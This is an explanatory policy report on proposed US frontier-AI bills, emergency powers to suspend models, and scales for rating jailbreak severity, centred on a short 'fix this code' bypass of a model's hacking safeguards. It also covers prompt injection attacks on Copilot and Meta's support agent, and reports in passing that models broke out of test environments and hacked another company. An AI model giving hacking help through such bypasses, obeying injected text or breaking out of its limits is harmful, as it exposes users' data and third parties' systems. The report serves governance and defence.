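| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
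| Form | Revised version of a July bill | Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who could block a model | The government | The government, by withholding approval for release | The commerce secretary, before release or by emergency order |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | The regulator's conditions for approval | Standards set by the government |

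Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, so doubt or delay would keep the model off the market. This is the Act's main difference from systems in which officials have to step in to block a release, where doubt or delay is more likely to let the model through. Licensing is therefore safer if officials are often slow to notice danger, but a slow or understaffed regulator would disrupt releases much more.

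Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass even though the government had helped test the model before its launch, so licensing alone wouldn't have dealt with it. Because people usually find jailbreaks after release, the most relevant proposal is the SAFE AI Act's emergency order to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says this authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The commerce secretary would get it almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

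Because of that delay, the secretary could have the power to stop a model well before the evaluators and standards that should inform the decision are in place. For up to a year and a half, an emergency order might depend on evidence similar to that used for the Fable order, such as a report from another company and a few days of phone calls.

The bills also differ on who should produce the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that required testing is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September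 2026) seems to favour something in between, calling independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, as well as create a power to block models.

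The three bills are far from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version of that bill, but no Republican has formally sponsored the revised version. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer now, and its sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

### Emergency powers or published grounds

Jacobs argues that fast action is justified because companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Some of Jacobs's colleagues would go further. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company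 Hugging Face. Such an attack can end before a hearing begins, so a government that always had to wait ten working days would often act too late. Trump administration officials took a similar view of Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic and the Institute for Law & AI want the law to set out a process instead. The institute says the Fable order was improvised, relied on legally questionable authority and lacked due process. Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, also emphasises clear rules and outside checks on the companies' work.

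If Commerce had been required to publish its reasoning in June, outside researchers could have checked within days whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new. Publication would also make it harder for the government to use a security power to punish a company for something else. To reduce the risk of teaching attackers the jailbreak, the government could publish its assessment of the danger and show the prompts only to the provider and a few vetted testers.

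Anthropic's support for a statutory power is limited. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. This isn't damning by itself, because almost any law with conditions and a right of appeal would be harder to use than a confidential letter. But Hashim also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models hard to block.

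The two positions are easier to combine than the quarrel in June suggested. A law could let officials halt a model at once but have the order lapse after a few days unless they publish their grounds and defend them before a judge. The EU's rule for urgent cases works partly like this, since the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A time limit would also reduce the cost of a mistaken suspension. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a suspension costs 200 million users 5 cents each a day, ending it after 5 days instead of 19 would save them $140 million.

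## How to judge whether a jailbreak is serious enough

Officials who can halt a model at short notice still have to decide whether a particular jailbreak is serious enough to justify it. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had no shared way to rate one, so their argument over Fable 5 was partly about what "serious" meant. On 26 June, CNAS published four criteria for rating jailbreaks. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Either proposal would have helped in June by showing which fact to check, but neither sets a threshold for when a provider should suspend a model.

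### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

The CJS scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. An assessor scores each one on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, published exploits and other public AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
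- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but then produces expert-level exploits scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that produces beginners' material scores low on gain and high on ease.

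Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model produces work at the level of a domain expert, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if many of the model's answers are wrong, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth. For discoverability, a technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential gets 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which ordinary testing by a security team would find the technique.

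The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

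A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, assessors can raise the computed level but not lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one.

Adding the scores can produce odd results. If all four axes ran from 0 to 4, a famous one-line prompt that gives attackers slight help with many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, difficult technique that makes experts much faster at finding one kind of serious flaw might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Assessors can raise the second rating if they think it is too low, but they can't lower the first. But if they gave the famous prompt 0 for capability gain instead of 1, its rating would drop to CJS-0, so a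 one-point disagreement on that axis can matter more than a large disagreement on any other.

### Why the same answer can score differently later

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak that produces the same output today is a CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

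The 2021 version also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would get 0 for breadth, which would lower its total, even though that one flaw was enough to cause a worldwide emergency.

Public tools keep improving, so assessors have to date each rating and redo it from time to time. Worryingly, poor safeguards at one company can also make a jailbreak at another look less serious, if assessors count jailbroken rival models among attackers' existing tools. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Fable 5 resisted jailbreaking.

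That is the right result for deciding whether to suspend one model, since attackers would switch to the weaker one. But it could mislead a regulator responsible for the whole market. If five models can all give the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one adds little, and the regulator might never act on any of them.

### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass twice

If weaker public models could match Fable 5's results, as Anthropic reported, the capability gain was 0 and the bypass was a CJS-0. If the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, as David Sacks believed, it belonged near the top of the scale. The table shows its score under each assumption.

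| Axis | On Anthropic's evidence | If the government's fears were right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models gave the same results | 4, because no other public model had these abilities |
| Breadth | Not needed | High, because the technique would work on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | High, because the request was short and plain |
| Discoverability | Not needed | High, because many users might try it by chance |
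| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4, or close to it |

The two sides had little reason to disagree about how easy the jailbreak was to use. Katie Moussouris gives the prompt as three ordinary words in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026). Discoverability is harder to score. When the order arrived on 12 June, the technique was in a confidential report, which suggests a low score. Three days later it was in the press, which means full marks. But so many programmers ask a model to fix their code that an assessor could reasonably have given it full marks from the start.

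The result therefore depends on whether the technique let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models could not. Both sides could probably have agreed on that test. Anthropic writes that it would not want malicious actors to have a jailbreak that lets Fable reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can.

Amazon's samples couldn't settle the question because they contained only published flaws and ones the researchers had planted. A better test would have used real, unpublished flaws. Glasswing partners could perhaps have supplied some. Testers could then have given the same code and the same request to Fable 5 and several rivals, and counted the flaws each model found.

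The answer might have fallen between the two columns. Mitchell says a technique also counts if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. If Fable 5 found the same flaws as its rivals in half the time, some assessors would give it a 1. The fact that the prompt was easy and well known would then count in full, and the bypass could score well above CJS-0.

Moussouris's defence of the model would even be a reason to raise the level further. Willison quotes her as saying that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. One of Anthropic's grounds for a higher rating is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability and so will take a long time to patch.

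### The CNAS criteria and responses

CNAS covers jailbreaks of every kind, including those for biological weapons, and describes steps on each of its four criteria without assigning numbers:

- **Universality** runs from a single prompt, through many prompts on one subject, to many subjects.
- **Depth** runs from one exchange, through a longer conversation, to a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
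- **Unlocks** runs from mild or already available help to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion** runs from one expert team that can reproduce the technique to a prompt that anyone can copy.

Three of CNAS's criteria resemble Anthropic's axes. Unlocks is close to capability gain, universality to breadth, and diffusion to discoverability. Depth has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's CJS scale, which is a weakness because a serious attack on a computer system can take hundreds of exchanges. Anthropic covers depth partly through breadth, reasoning that a broad technique is more likely to work on every step of an attack. But a technique could work on many tasks and still fail after one reply, and CNAS's criteria separate those two properties more clearly.

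CNAS's criteria have no equivalent of Anthropic's zero rule. This makes them less abrupt, but it also lets officials treat a broad, deep and widely known jailbreak as serious even if it gives attackers nothing new.

CNAS wants the government to match its response to the risk. For the model itself, the options range from patching the jailbreak to correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to verified users, or cutting off public access. Officials can also strengthen the defenses of likely targets. CNAS doesn't specify which combination of ratings should lead to which response, so two officials could give a jailbreak the same ratings on all four criteria and still disagree on whether to shut the model down.

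On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would rate low on unlocks and fairly low on universality. It would probably also rate low on depth, because Amazon's testers carried out some of the steps by hand. It would rate high on diffusion once the press printed the prompt. A patch seems like the natural response to those ratings. If the government was right, the bypass would rate high on at least unlocks, universality and diffusion, and cutting off public access would be defensible.

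### Who scores, and who settles a dispute

Anthropic's draft gives companies and governments a common vocabulary but no independent judge of severity. Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with rubrics they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this gives companies a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. The rule against lowering a CJS level offers little protection, because a company that wants a low rating can score capability gain as 0 from the start.

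CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide when it can be made public. The agencies would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They have less reason than a developer to play down a jailbreak, but they may have reasons to exaggerate it. The NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls on Anthropic's models before Fable 5 came out, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order.

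Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include these cases. This seems the most practical of the ideas, because a company that kept overruling experts would damage its reputation. In the longer run, they want an outside organisation to grade jailbreaks for the whole industry. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the problem first-hand but may also benefit from a larger role for outside testers.

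### Whether a score can be ready within hours

The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June. Nobody could have finished a careful assessment in that time, but a few hours might have been enough to do a useful part of one. Testers with the original prompts can repeat them on Fable 5 and half a dozen rival models in an afternoon.

A quick test like this is more useful for confirming danger than for ruling it out. If the jailbroken model succeeds where every rival fails, the capability gain is probably above 0, and officials have a reason to act while testing continues. If the rivals succeed too, the gain is 0 on those samples, but the technique might still be valuable on harder code. Checking that, and finding out how many other tasks the technique works on, could take days. Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the report and the evidence.

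Automated scoring is faster. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 for use with a bug-bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. In one of its tests on biological weapons, software checks the model's answer for particular technical content, and the researcher can submit the jailbreak if the answer scores at least 70%. This check could take minutes. But it mainly measures what the model revealed, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether attackers could have got the same thing elsewhere.

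### Attacks on agents fit badly

Neither proposal works well for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's axes measure how much a model helps an attacker hack. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the model would have exposed an employee's files because it had access to them, without teaching the attacker anything.

The attack on Meta's support assistant is just as hard to score. Strangers used it to take over thousands of Instagram accounts without learning any hacking skills. One assessor might therefore score the capability gain as 0, which would rate one of the most damaging attacks of the year as informational. Another might give it a 4 because no existing tool could reset those passwords so easily. CNAS's depth criterion mentions agents, but it only covers whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long task, and doesn't cover whose accounts the agent can access.

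Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the related criticism that a rating for the technique alone leaves out where the model is used. The same technique is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. Each company that uses the model would therefore have to work out its own exposure. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't do this, judging by their record with ordinary software flaws.

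OWASP is developing a separate scoring system, AIVSS, which focuses first on agents. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, considers AIVSS the natural place for a jailbreak scale too. For now, it makes more sense to treat an injection as a flaw in the attacked product, as the US vulnerability database did for the malicious release of Amazon Q.

### What a severity score leaves out

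For two decades, security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores because they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed. Resilient Cyber also cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

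None of the CJS scale's four axes records whether criminals are using the jailbreak either, although active use can matter more than anything else. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since its example of the most severe kind of jailbreak is one "being used to actively cause a devastating impact" on power grids or banks. In such a case, the company promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It could add evidence of active use from its own logs to every rating.

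The four axes don't provide all the information needed to decide on a suspension. Capability gain is a rough guide to U, the share of the harm that can't move to a substitute, and the other three axes help estimate H, the harm expected through the model. None of them measures C, the loss to legitimate users. A suspension might be justified after a CJS-3 jailbreak of a little-used research preview, but would be a mistake for a model running in thousands of hospitals. The decision also depends on how long a repair would take.

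### How researchers report jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only if people who find jailbreaks tell someone who can score them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the main companies in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any real way to report jailbreaks.

| Company | Route for outsiders | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | No payment, and researchers must agree the timing of publication |
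| Anthropic, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement and an internal rubric |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement covering all findings |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Excluded from the company's bounty programme |
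| Meta | None listed | Excluded from its programme for reporting security flaws |

Barton-Cooper used the email address in October 2025 to send what was then xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. The two researchers disagree, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

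Confidentiality agreements help keep jailbreaks from criminals until the company fixes them. But under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company grades jailbreaks under its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants can't discuss them without permission, even after they are fixed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company graded fairly. The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful prompts and answers secret, but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies and, after a repair or a fixed period, describe their work in general terms.

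The bounty programme also measures severity differently from the CJS scale. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are, so a jailbreak could earn a large bounty even if another model would give the same answers.

Legal risk may discourage companies from keeping good records. A victim who sues could cite a documented warning as evidence of negligence, and a CJS-4 rating in the company's files would be a particularly clear one. A law requiring companies to log and rate jailbreaks would reduce the advantage of not knowing about them.

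Software companies solved much of this problem through CERT/CC, a centre that has taken reports of flaws since 1988, passed them to every affected company and published them after allowing time for repairs. It can handle jailbreaks too, but it can't make companies cooperate. In March 2025, it reported a jailbreak to several AI companies. DeepSeek replied that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, according to a note by Cullen. Anthropic had sent no statement seven weeks later. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models directly to the centre.

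### Little sign of adoption so far

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to write. No company seems to have announced that it uses the scale to rate jailbreaks of its own models, and no government appears to have adopted it as a test for suspension.

That month, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS, Ferreira reported. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. It is unclear whether the Forum means to replace the CJS scale or build on it. A single scale backed by the Forum would make it easier to compare jailbreaks at rival companies, but the companies whose models were jailbroken would still control the scale.
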